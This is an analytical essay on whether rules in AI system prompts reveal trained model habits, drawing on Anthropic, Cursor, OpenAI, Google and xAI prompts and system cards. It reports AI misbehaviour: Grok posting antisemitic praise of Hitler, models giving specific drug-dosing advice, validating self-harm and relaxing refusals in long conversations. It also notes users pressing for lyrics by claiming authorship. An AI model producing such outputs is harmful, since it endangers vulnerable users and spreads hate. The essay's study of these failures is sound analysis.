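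Read as a warning sign, this rule suggests that Claude kept reciting lyrics. Willison had popularised that way of reading prompts, but here he considered the timing. He doubted it was a coincidence that the rule appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026) reports that the publishers sued on Friday, 28 August, four days before the release. They want up to $150,000 for each song that Anthropic willfully infringed, according to Hong's *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026), and they say the works number in the thousands or tens of thousands. For 10,000 songs, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A company facing damages that large might ban lyrics even if its model almost never produced them.

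But four days is a short time to write and test a rule, and Anthropic had a legal motive long before this suit. Hong counts five music suits against the company, the first from October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024) reports that in December 2024 Anthropic agreed with the publishers in that first case to apply guardrails against infringing output in its future models. The new suit may have led Anthropic to add the rule sooner, or Anthropic may already have planned it.

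The rule also makes an exception for lyrics and poems published before 1929. US law protects works of that age for 95 years after publication, so 1929 was the legal cutoff in 2024, and by 2026 it had moved to 1931. Someone may have drafted the exception in 2024, or Anthropic may have wanted a safety margin. Either way, the date suggests that the rule concerns copyright, since a rule correcting a verbal habit wouldn't need one.

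In the lawsuit, the publishers allege that Claude can reproduce lyrics "verbatim" when prompted, according to Claims Journal. That is an ability, which a model can get from pre-training on many copies of a famous song. An inclination would show up, for instance, if Claude quoted the chorus when someone had only asked what a song meant. Anthropic deliberately trained Claude to do what users ask, and a model trained that way will recite lyrics it has memorized when a user requests them.

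Anthropic's defence relies on much the same distinction. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarises an April filing in which the company argues that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyric outputs. As the defendant, Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. The publishers have asked the court to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs both in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The public record may not settle the matter soon. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in late October the judge complained of getting no clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

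Anthropic hasn't published a test that would help. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has sections on self-harm, disordered eating and elections but none on lyrics or copyright.

Much of the rule's wording describes what users do, such as pasting in single lines or claiming to have written the song, but the instruction to keep declining may reflect a real weakness in the model. The system card says that in long conversations Fable 5.1 "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". Reviewers saw this in safety tests, not in requests for lyrics, but a model with that weakness would need such an instruction. Anthropic may therefore have written the rule for legal reasons but based part of it on the model's habits.

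Anthropic extended the ban to drawings, including any "known character, mascot, or brand figure". Willison suggests that Fable may now draw well enough with code for this to be a problem. If so, the rule followed an improvement in the model, since a developer has little reason to forbid drawings of Sonic the Hedgehog if its model can't draw a recognisable one.

Later changes to the prompt could provide further evidence, because a rule that Anthropic wrote for legal reasons should change when the legal risk changes, even if the model stays the same. In November a federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic therefore still has plenty of reason to keep the rule.

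### What customers like

Cursor bans its model from using the largest size of heading, but in the same instruction, which nilenso quotes, it also tells the model that users "love it" when it organises messages under second- and third-level headings. Anthropic tells Claude to keep headings and other formatting to a minimum. The models are different, so both instructions could be correcting trained habits, with Cursor's model using too few headings and Claude too many. But it's simpler to suppose that programmers want headings when they scan a long summary of changes, while people having a chat don't.

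Someone at Cursor probably did see the model use the largest heading, since users found it overwhelming. But people normally use that size for a document's title, so the model could have learned it from ordinary writing without overusing it. This would be a quirk only if the model used large headings more often than a competent writer would, and Cursor has published no figures on that.

The opposite rules about software tests are harder to interpret. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works. OpenAI tells Codex not to add tests to a project that has none, while Google tells Gemini CLI to add them when it adds a feature or fixes a bug. A reader looking for quirks would conclude that OpenAI's model writes too many tests and Google's too few. nilenso quotes both rules and asks why they differ, but doesn't offer an answer.

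The two rules conflict only when a project has no tests, since both agents can add tests to a project that already has some. When there are none, the developer has to decide whether a programmer working on someone else's project should leave it as it is or improve it. Experienced programmers disagree about this, so the two companies could have written these rules for models with identical habits. Running both models on the same untested projects without either rule would show whether their habits differ, but neither company has published such a comparison.

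A developer may also write a rule to protect its brand, and such a rule can look like a correction of a trained quirk. Cursor tells its model Composer to give its name as Composer and say that Cursor trained it, which any company might want. A second line says that Composer is not GPT-4 or GPT-5, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso points out that some models with downloadable weights confidently call themselves GPT-4, apparently because that name is so common in their training data, and suspects the same problem here. The second line fits this explanation better than the branding one, because a company that cared only about its brand could have stopped after the first.

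### Words and orders from elsewhere in the prompt

Cursor also tells its model to refer to code changes as "edits", not "patches". nilenso suspects that the model overuses "patch" because it edits files with the `apply_patch` tool, rather than because of a habit from training. The word appears in the instructions and again whenever the model changes a file. After an hour of work, the text the model reads may contain "patch" dozens of times, and a model that predicts likely words will tend to repeat it.

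Renaming the tool and counting how often the model still says "patch" would test this. The result might be mixed, because OpenAI has trained at least one of its models on the `apply_patch` format, and that training could also make the model more likely to use the word. Alternatively, Cursor may have wanted the model's vocabulary to match the rest of the product.

Willison found a clear example of a model echoing its prompt. To illustrate the ban on drawing characters, Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample answer that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same answer, including the axolotl. That isn't surprising for an identical request, but Willison also wondered whether the example would make the model slightly more likely to bring up axolotls in general.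 If it did, and Anthropic then banned axolotls, the ban would look like another goblin rule, even though the cause would be the example in the same prompt.

Long prompts can also contain conflicting instructions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI for instructions that interfere with one another. Mason divided the 1,490-line Claude Code prompt into 56 blocks and labelled 21 cases of interference by hand.

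Four of them were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool that keeps a list of tasks. Anthropic told Claude to "ALWAYS use" it in one part of the prompt and to "NEVER use" it in the instructions for saving changes to a project's history and proposing them to other programmers. The first order is a more likely reason for the second than a trained tendency to overuse to-do lists, which is what someone who read only the second might suspect. A model that has just read that it must always use a tool will probably use it where nobody wants it. Askell's line against false balance in the Claude 3 prompt had the same kind of origin.

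In another 13 cases, Anthropic stated the same constraint in two or three places with slightly different wording. For example, the instruction to read a file before editing it appeared in a general section and again with each of two tools. Mason attributes these overlaps to separate teams adding to the same document. This is another reason not to treat repetition as a sign that a model kept disobeying.

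In Gemini CLI, Google asked the model to explain each tool call in a sentence beforehand, but also to keep its output under three lines and not routinely narrate its tool use. On a task that needs several calls, the model can't follow both instructions. A user who sees it break the limit may complain that it talks too much, and an engineer may respond with a stricter limit. Readers would then take the stricter limit as proof of a trained habit, when the model had only been following the other instruction.

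Mason examined only the text of the prompts and didn't run the agents, so the study doesn't show how often a contradiction changes what they do. No second person checked the 21 labels. Language models produced another 152 findings across the three prompts, and in October 2026 Mason withdrew an earlier claim that human review had guarded against invented findings. The contradictions about TodoWrite don't depend on those findings, since anyone can compare the quoted instructions.

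### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account on X, which replies to people's posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people suspected that xAI had trained the model to hold such views.

xAI published a different explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to the code that prepares the bot's input, and described this code as independent of the language model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. xAI said it found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and measuring what changes. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In a thread full of hateful posts, these lines together come close to an order to join in.

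xAI removed the old instructions. It also deleted a line from its public prompt, added only days earlier, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

None of these instructions mentioned Hitler or Jews, so the content of the posts came from the model and from the threads it was reading. xAI said that the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values", which implies that training hadn't made those values strong enough to override a few sentences about tone. Another model might have refused when given the same lines, but nobody has published that comparison. xAI also had an interest in blaming text that it could delete in minutes, and it released no figures from its ablations. We can conclude at most that training left Grok easy to push in this direction, not that Grok was antisemitic by default.

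The episode also helped lead xAI to add a later rule to Grok 4's prompt against trusting outside sources about Grok's identity. When Grok 4 searched for its surname, it found a meme that came from posts the X bot had written under the faulty prompt, before Grok 4's release. xAI had already withdrawn that prompt when it wrote the rule.

### Drugs and self-harm

Some harms are so serious that a careful developer would write a rule without waiting for a failure. A rule about drugs or self-harm is therefore weak evidence of a quirk by itself, but Anthropic's system cards show that Claude's recent rules on both subjects followed failures in testing.

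Willison described a paragraph about illegal drugs as new in the Fable 5.1 prompt. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to give life-saving information, such as the signs of an overdose, but no specific guidance on doses, timing or combinations. Only the wording was new, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, from June, says the company had already added similar instructions before releasing that model. The underlying model kept giving specific advice on drug use when it judged that the person would go ahead regardless, and Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8.

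Fable 5.1 still had the problem in September. Anthropic tested it through the API with no system prompt and again on claude.ai with a near-final version of its prompt.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm handled well | 60% | 94% |
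| Conversations about elections handled well | 90% | 88% |

Fable 5.1 did almost two percentage points worse on harmful requests than Claude Opus 5 when tested without a system prompt, so a system prompt can't have caused the gap. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then described in detail how to inject more safely.

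It is less clearly a quirk. Many doctors and charities give drug users this kind of advice to reduce harm, and Anthropic calls the line between reducing harm and enabling drug use "genuinely difficult to draw". It also graded strictly, so some answers counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. The rule shows that the model and its developer drew the line in different places, but not that training had gone wrong in the way the goblin reward had.

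The table compares whole prompts, so it can't show the effect of the drug paragraph alone. It does show that a prompt can cause unwanted behaviour as well as reduce it. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests without the prompt and about one in 300 with it, so someone who blamed training for such a refusal on claude.ai would have been wrong.

The line telling Claude not to say that self-harm works or helps also has a documented history. Breunig thought it was there to further counter a trained desire to please people. Anthropic's account confirms the behaviour but not that explanation. In June, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes validated self-harm as an effective way of coping, that earlier models had done so at a similar rate, and that prompt changes had affected this habit less than others. In September it found the tendency again in Fable 5.1 and, just before launch,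 added the new line, which helped only partly.

This rule is among the most likely to describe a trained habit, because the behaviour appeared without a prompt, persisted across models and resisted an earlier correction. But the cause may not be a tendency to please users. Fable 5.1 made these remarks in answers that discouraged self-harm, and it typically acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, which it could have learned from people's own accounts or from medical writing.

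Other rules make up for missing information or a weak skill rather than correct an inclination. Anthropic tells Claude to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the helpline that Claude may otherwise recommend has closed. Claude learned to recommend the old helpline in training, but only because the recommendation was correct when people wrote it down. Breunig found similar rules in a Claude prompt from 2025, which gave the name of the new US president and told Claude to number each letter when counting the letters in a word. Counting letters is hard for models because they receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

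A developer can also have good reason to write a rule after a test finds no failures. In Anthropic's test of 300 harmful requests about elections, Claude Opus 5 handled every request safely without a system prompt. But a model that gave harmful answers to 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of passing a 300-request test without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Across millions of conversations, even a failure rate well below 1% could produce many harmful answers.

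Cost can justify a rule in the same way. Cursor tells its model never to generate "an extremely long hash" or binary code, because such output is expensive and useless to the user. A hash is a string of seemingly random characters that identifies a file. nilenso had never seen or heard of a model producing such output. A single long and expensive case may have prompted the rule.

### Where each explanation breaks the inference

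A rule reveals a quirk only if someone observed the behaviour, it came from the current model itself, and training produced it without the developer intending it. The explanations in this section differ in which of these conditions fails.

| Reason for the rule | Step that fails |
|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Step 1, if nobody had seen Claude volunteer lyrics. If Claude recited them only on request, step 4, because Anthropic meant it to follow requests. |
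| Product taste | Step 1, if the developer was only stating a preference. Step 4, if the model was doing something normal that didn't suit the product. |
| Interference within the prompt | Step 2 |
| A prompt that caused the behaviour | Step 2, although training may have left the model easy to steer |
| Precaution | Step 1, unless tests or reports show a failure |
| Missing facts or skills | Step 1, if the developer foresaw the error. Otherwise all four may hold, but the rule reveals a gap and not an inclination. |

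## Which model does a rule describe, and what does its removal mean?

A rule may correct a habit that an earlier model learned in training but the current model never had. Developers usually edit the previous model's prompt rather than write a new one, and they keep most of its lines.

Anthropic launched version 2.0 of Claude Code in September 2025 with a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the system prompt before and after the launch, using text visible while the program runs. Anthropic removed 26 of the 188 lines and added 7, so 162 of the new prompt's 169 lines (96%) came from the old one. The new model may well have shared many of its predecessors' habits, but the surviving lines don't show which ones. A developer can also give one prompt to several models at once, as Anthropic did when it applied the same length limits to three models.

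A rule prompted by a newer model's behavior may also be added to an older model's prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) gives three dated versions of one model's prompt. The version of 30 October 2026 adds an instruction not to quote or paraphrase the user's messages, since this "can come across as rude". Anthropic put the same sentence in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 on the same day. Neither model's first prompt had it. Perhaps both models often repeated users' words back to them, but someone may have noticed the habit in only one of them, or in the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

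That day, Anthropic also added a passage to Opus 5's prompt alone, telling the model to avoid "mannered devices", including asides between dashes, the "not X, but Y" pattern and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Anthropic was revising both prompts but chose to add this passage to only one, so it is better evidence about Opus 5 than the shared sentence is. It is still not conclusive, because a company may spend less effort on an older model's style.

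An old model's prompt can get a new date without anyone having reconsidered how the model behaves. On 9 November, Anthropic updated the product information in the Opus 4.8 prompt but not its rules on behaviour. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has a version from the same day, with the same updated list of current models.

Some rules are older than the finished model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and dated its first prompt the same day, so its staff must have written the prompt before the public had used the model. They could draw on their own tests, as OpenAI's employees did with goblins, and on complaints about earlier models. But if they tested a version still in training, later training could have weakened a habit after they wrote a rule against it.

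Old lines also survive because removing a rule is harder to justify than adding one. A single bad answer can be enough reason to add a line, but anyone who deletes one has to consider every task it might have been helping with. In Willison's (2026) interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that changes to the Claude Code prompt need approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the program. His colleague Cat Wu said the team runs many tests but still isn't completely confident that an edit improves the output.

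### The 80% cut in Claude Code

In the same July 2026 interview, Shihipar confirmed that Anthropic had cut the Claude Code prompt by 80%. The cut applied to both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Anthropic intended it for future models too. Wu added that each model now has its own system prompt and that older models still receive the full text.

Shihipar gave more detail on 24 July in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The article puts the cut at "over 80%" for models like Opus 5 and Fable 5, and reports "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". It doesn't name the evaluations or give scores.

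Some of the text went away, but some only moved.

| Old prompt | New arrangement | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write no comments by default, and never more than one short line | Match the comments in the surrounding code | Newer models have better judgement |
| Examples of how to use each tool | Tools designed so that their use is clear | Examples limited what newer models tried |
| Tool instructions in both the prompt and the tool's description | Instructions in the description only | Earlier models sometimes needed repetition |
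| Detailed guidance on code review and verification | Separate files that Claude loads when it needs them | The guidance was crucial, but only for some tasks |

Anthropic withdrew less than 80% of its instructions, because Claude can still load some of those removed from the system prompt, such as the guidance on code review. Someone who compared only the two system prompts would count that guidance as deleted.

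Anthropic's result suggests that much of the full prompt did not reflect Fable 5's own quirks, or at least that the model no longer needed most of those lines to write working code. If Fable 5 had been prone to serious mistakes on every point the old prompt covered, some of them should have shown up in the tests once the lines were gone.

But coding evaluations mostly check whether the code works, so a model could comment on every line and still get the same score. The result is therefore evidence against habits that break code, but it provides little evidence about habits that only annoy users. Wu described separate behavioural tests for those habits, such as Claude Code telling users to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part task and asking whether to continue. Wu said these tests don't yet cover everything, and Anthropic reported no behavioural results for the shorter prompt.

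Anthropic wrote that without the old rule on comments, older models' comments "would be incorrect in many cases". That confirms that the rule addressed a real problem in earlier models, but possibly not the one outsiders had in mind. Sriraman's conjecture about tutorials concerned how many comments models write. If Anthropic meant that the comments were wrong, even a model that wrote few of them could have needed the rule. But "incorrect" might also mean "inappropriate", which would fit Sriraman's conjecture better.

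Anthropic says that earlier models sometimes needed to be given an instruction more than once, and could be more likely to follow instructions near the end of the text than at the start. This may help explain the seven copies of the line about parallel tool calls, and it gives some support to the view that developers repeat rules they struggle to get a model to follow. But the difficulty may have been getting the model to notice the prompt at all, which can happen with any instruction, whether or not it goes against a trained habit.

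Both Anthropic employees also gave reasons for removing a rule that were unrelated to whether the model still had the habit. Shihipar said that "do not" instructions have a very strong effect on Claude and can confuse it when a user later asks for the opposite. In Anthropic's sessions, a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Wu described an instruction to verify every user interface change, which was right perhaps 90% of the time but excessive when someone only wanted to reword a label. A developer might drop or soften such rules even if the model still had the habit they were meant to correct.

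The full prompt is now a better guide to Anthropic's older models than to its newest ones. It still doesn't describe any single older model, because its rules built up over several models and Anthropic kept the whole prompt for all the older ones. The separate prompts should make future comparisons easier. If Anthropic gives a rule to one model but not another, readers will at least have a reason to ask how the two models differ.

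### The rule against "honestly"

Breunig tracked nine instructions, including rules on emojis, lists, actions written between asterisks, and several overused words, through the prompts of four models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. He concluded that Anthropic targets many such instructions during training, so the prompt no longer needs them, but that some habits come back.

Some rules disappear from the published prompts, and some return. The rule about asterisks was in the Opus 4.6 prompt but is missing from those for Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The Opus 4.8 prompt had a rule on emojis, which the Opus 5 prompt lacks. Anthropic also told Opus 4.8 not to use reflective listening, which means repeating a person's feelings back to them, in a way that amplifies negative emotions. It left this line out of the first Opus 5 prompt in July, then put it back by 30 October. Opus 5 was the same model on both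 dates, so the line's absence in July did not necessarily mean that training had made it unnecessary.

The ban on "honestly" and similar words has changed most often.

| Prompt | Banned words | Reason in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" | None |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | No ban | – |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | "genuinely", "honestly", "actually" | None |
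| Fable 5, 9 June | No ban | – |
| Opus 5, 24 July | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" | They come across as disingenuous |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 |

When the ban disappeared in April, Willison reasonably presumed that the new model, Opus 4.7, no longer misbehaved in the same way. Six weeks later, Anthropic was banning two of the three words again. Training might have removed the habit from Opus 4.7 and brought it back in Opus 4.8, or Opus 4.7 might have kept the habit and Anthropic might have dropped the rule too soon. Nobody has published counts of these words that would show which happened.

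The Opus 4.7 prompt, which dropped the ban, also contains one of the banned words. In a new section, Anthropic told Claude to ask questions first only when a request is "genuinely unanswerable". Since models tend to echo their prompts, this may have slightly encouraged Claude to use "genuinely".

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.8 prompt twice in the autumn but left its word list unchanged, even though Opus 5 had a different list by then. If Anthropic had been copying a single list from model to model, "actually" would probably have appeared in both or in neither. It seems more likely that someone had noticed slightly different words in each model.

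The Fable 5.1 rule is weaker evidence about that model, because it matches the Opus 5 rule word for word, including the explanation. Anthropic could have copied it without checking whether Fable 5.1 needed it. Willison described the words as a common complaint about Claude's style, which suggests that users had seen them in several models' writing.

Breunig guesses that the habit either was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or came to Anthropic's attention too late. The dates also make the first explanation more likely, provided that Fable 5.1 had the habit at all. Anthropic had been banning "honestly" since at least February, almost seven months before it released Fable 5.1, so it must have known about the habit, although a report about this particular model might still have come late.

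In October, Anthropic added "honest caveat" to the Opus 5 prompt as a stock phrase to avoid. The ban on "honestly" had been in place since July, so the model may have found another way to announce its honesty, much as Claude had replaced "Certainly" with other affirmations in 2024. Anthropic had also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 not to make remarks such as "I need to be honest". These rules are good evidence that Anthropic's training repeatedly produces models that vouch for their own sincerity, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular release, such as Opus 4.7 or Fable 5, had the habit.

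### Reasons for deleting a rule

A rule may be deleted because the model no longer has the quirk it was meant to correct. Askell confirmed this reason in one case, the rule against "Certainly". Breunig found what looked like many more cases when he compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. All the lines he had identified as hot fixes were gone, including one on counting letters and one against "hackneyed imagery" in poems. He asked Claude 4 how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and it answered correctly without the old instruction.

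Breunig thought that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with these problems in post-training. That is plausible, but he tested only one question, which had become famous for exposing models' mistakes. A model could have learned the answer from online discussion and still miscount the letters in other words. He reported no test of the poems.

Training can also make a line unnecessary without changing the model's inclinations. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic stated that Donald Trump was the current US president. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny it, because its knowledge stopped too early and it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. The newer model had presumably learned the fact from more recent text.

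A developer may delete a rule because it does harm, as Anthropic did with the length limits. Some rules become harmful only when a better model arrives. In Fable 5's search instructions, Anthropic recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. For Fable 5.1, it replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as needed "and no more". Breunig suspects that Claude had begun to follow the numbers too literally. He also mentions a review by Mike Taylor, who gave Fable an existing set of instructions for making presentations and got terrible results. The slides were much better after Taylor deleted much of the instructions.

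OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. In its coding tests, shorter prompts raised scores and reduced the total text the model processed by 41–66%. If the old instructions had merely been useless, scores should have stayed about the same. But OpenAI removed repeated instructions and examples together, so its figures don't show that any particular rule was harmful.

A company may also delete a rule because it never worked. Outsiders can rarely identify such a rule, since few companies announce that an instruction failed. Claude Code's rule against "You're absolutely right" may be an example, as many users thought it had failed.

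Sometimes a rule disappears because the company has changed its mind about what it wants. Anthropic told Claude 3.7 to answer most questions from its own knowledge and to offer a web search if one might help. It told Claude 4 to search immediately when a question depended on recent information. Breunig took this as a sign that Anthropic had become more confident in its search tool, or that more people were using Claude to search. The old rule's removal doesn't mean that training had corrected a habit of searching too often.

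Finally, Anthropic may have moved the text to a part or version of the prompt that it doesn't publish, as it apparently did with the rules for ending abusive conversations.

### The missing lines on dependence

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic's system prompts told several Claude models that the company did not want people to rely on Claude too much. The prompts told Claude never to thank someone just for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or keep repeating that it was willing to continue. This passage was in the Fable 5 prompt but not in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Breunig called it an interesting deletion and wished he could see the data behind it. He thought the rule had at best made conversations end too abruptly and at worst led people to use Claude less.

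The prompts for the other models make it doubtful that the rule was deleted because Fable 5.1 no longer clung to its users.

| Prompt | Passage on dependence |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | Present |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Present |
| Opus 5, 24 July | Absent |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | Absent |
| Opus 4.8, 30 October | Absent |

Anthropic removed the passage from the Opus 4.8 prompt without changing the model. New training might explain why Anthropic left the passage out for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but it can't explain this removal. Opus 4.8 may never have needed the passage and only inherited it from an older prompt, in which case Anthropic could have discovered this while testing newer models and then deleted it. Otherwise, Anthropic must have decided that the passage was harmful, ineffective or no longer company policy, or moved it elsewhere.

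The commercial explanation would worry people most. But if Anthropic had wanted Claude to hold on to its users, it would also have had good reason to remove a related rule. In April, Willison noticed a new line in the Opus 4.7 prompt that told Claude not to ask users to stay once they were ready to end a conversation. That line is still in the later prompts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and it is also in the Fable 5.1 prompt.

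The surviving line is narrower than the passage Anthropic deleted. It applies only when someone has indicated they want to leave, so it doesn't stop Claude from inviting a lonely person to keep talking. Anthropic may have relaxed its policy on those invitations while keeping the rule against the most obvious kind of pressure. Its motive could have been kinder than retaining users, since a model can seem cold if it avoids thanking a distressed person for reaching out or telling them it is still there to talk.

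There is also some reason to suspect that Anthropic moved the passage elsewhere. The prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 mention a reminder that Anthropic may attach to a user's message to help Claude keep its instructions over long conversations. Dependence is a particular risk in such conversations, so the reminder would be a sensible place for rules about it. But the passage also disappeared from the prompt for Opus 4.8, whose list of reminders doesn't include this one. Anthropic could have moved the passage to some other text that it doesn't publish.

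Anthropic most likely made a single decision and applied it to one prompt after another, rather than three models independently losing the same habit. The evidence doesn't show whether the decision was about tone, retention or where to put the instructions. It also doesn't show whether Claude often thanked people for reaching out in the first place, or whether it does so more often now that the rule is gone.

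## How strongly does a rule support the claim that a model has a quirk?

How strongly a rule supports the claim that a model has a quirk depends on how much more likely the developer was to write it if the model had the quirk than if it didn't. A rule that developers would write in either case is weak evidence, even if it closely matches the quirk. Readers can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to put a number on this comparison.

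### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. With odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after reading the rule = odds before × (chance of the rule with the habit ÷ chance of the rule without it)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. "The habit" means that a model the developer was running kept doing what the rule forbids, whatever the cause. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real prompts, so the values below are assumptions meant to show which probabilities matter.

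Suppose a model has 200 of 1,000 possible habits. Before reading the prompt, the chance that it has any given habit, called the prior, is 20%. Suppose the developer writes a rule against 30% of the real habits, which makes 60 rules. Out of caution, for legal reasons or as a matter of taste, the developer also writes rules against 3% of the 800 habits the model doesn't have, which adds 24. Of the 84 rules, 60 (71%) describe a real habit. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and odds of 2.5 to 1 are 71%.

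| What the reader finds | Prior | Chance of finding it with the habit | Chance without the habit | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary corrective rule | 20% | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| A generic rule, such as "be concise" | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| The goblin rule | 0.1% | 20% | 1 in a million | 200,000 | 99.5% |
| No rule | 20% | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 15% |

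The generic rule "be concise" is weaker evidence of a quirk than the ordinary rule against some other habit, because many developers whose models aren't wordy also ask for short answers, which cost less and are quicker to read. This is true even though a developer with a wordy model is more likely to write "be concise" (50%) than to write the ordinary rule (30%). On these figures, someone who sees "be concise" and concludes that the model rambles will be wrong two times out of three.

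The prior for the goblin quirk is much lower, since hardly anyone would have guessed in advance that a programming assistant kept mentioning goblins. The rule still makes the quirk nearly certain, because a needless rule against goblins is even less likely than the quirk. We can derive the one-in-a-million figure for a needless rule by considering a publicity stunt, which some people suspected. Suppose one developer in a thousand would plant a silly rule as a stunt, and would have a thousand equally silly subjects to choose from. The chance of a stunt about goblins is then one in a million.

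The result depends heavily on the chance of a needless goblin rule. If it were one in ten thousand, the probability of the habit would be 67%, and at one in a thousand it would be 17%. Oddness helps only if needless rules on the subject are much rarer than the habit, because an odd habit is also less likely to exist in the first place. That was a reasonable assumption for goblins, and OpenAI later confirmed the habit. It would be a poor assumption for a strange rule about a trademark, for example, because a lawyer might have requested the rule.

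### Why a missing rule proves little

Finding no rule lowers the probability that a model has an ordinary habit from 20% to 15%. Most habits never get a rule, so a reader should expect to find none whether or not the model has the habit. The absence of a rule matters even less in practice when the prior is high. If a reader is 60% sure that a model flatters people, because most of its rivals do, finding no rule against flattery lowers this only to 52%.

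If finding a rule about a habit raises our confidence that the model has the habit, finding no rule must lower that confidence at least slightly, because a habit that makes a rule more likely also makes a missing rule less likely. A reader who takes a rule as proof of the habit, and a missing rule as a sign that the developer hasn't noticed it yet, isn't using the prompt as evidence, since they would believe in the habit whatever the prompt contained.

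A deleted rule is more informative than one that never existed, since the developer evidently knew about the behaviour. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is 60% likely to have kept an old habit, and that the developer would drop the rule 30% of the time if the habit had survived and 70% of the time if it had gone. The deletion should then lower the reader's estimate from 60% to 39%. That is a substantial change, but the habit could still have survived. For example, Anthropic stopped banning "honestly" for Claude Opus 4.7 and banned it again for the next model in the series.

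### From the behaviour to its cause

So far the calculation covers only the behaviour. The other three steps from a rule to a quirk must also hold, and each needs its own chance, given that the earlier ones hold:

- The behaviour came from the model and not its surroundings (assume 90%).
- The current model has it (assume 80%).
- Training produced it without the developer intending it (assume 70%).

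Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, so the claim about training is about half as probable as the claim about behaviour. For "be concise", the probability falls from 33% to 17%. For the ordinary rule, it falls from 71% to 36%, so a reader can reasonably believe that the behaviour occurred and still doubt that the current model has a quirk.

The same three figures won't suit every rule. For the goblin rule, they would lower the estimate from 99.5% to 50%, which is too low. The last figure should be close to 100% for this rule, because no company would deliberately train a coding agent to mention goblins. The first should also be high, because people found the habit outside Codex too.

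A specific explanation of how training produced the habit is even less probable. Suppose a reader has four equally plausible explanations, including tutorials in the training data and rewards for long reasoning. For the ordinary rule, each has about a 9% chance of being right. Sriraman was therefore right to label his explanations of code comments and serial tool calls as conjectures, even though the case for the habits themselves was much stronger.

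### Features that make a rule stronger or weaker evidence

A feature of a rule is evidence of a quirk to the extent that it is more common in rules against real habits than in needless rules. **Exact wording** is usually good evidence, because a cautious developer who has never seen a problem might write "avoid filler" but would be unlikely to list particular words. As with the "Certainly" rule, such a list is better evidence of the general habit than of each item on it. Exact wording also overlaps with oddness. The goblin rule is odd largely because it names goblins, so raising the odds once for each feature would count the same fact twice.

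A rule is stronger evidence when it **first appears with a new model**, because old lines tend to stay in the prompt whether or not anyone needs them. Suppose a line from the previous prompt has a 95% chance of staying if the new model has the habit and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so keeping the line is almost no evidence that the new model has the habit. The line is still evidence about the older model, and if that model had the habit, the new one may well have inherited it.

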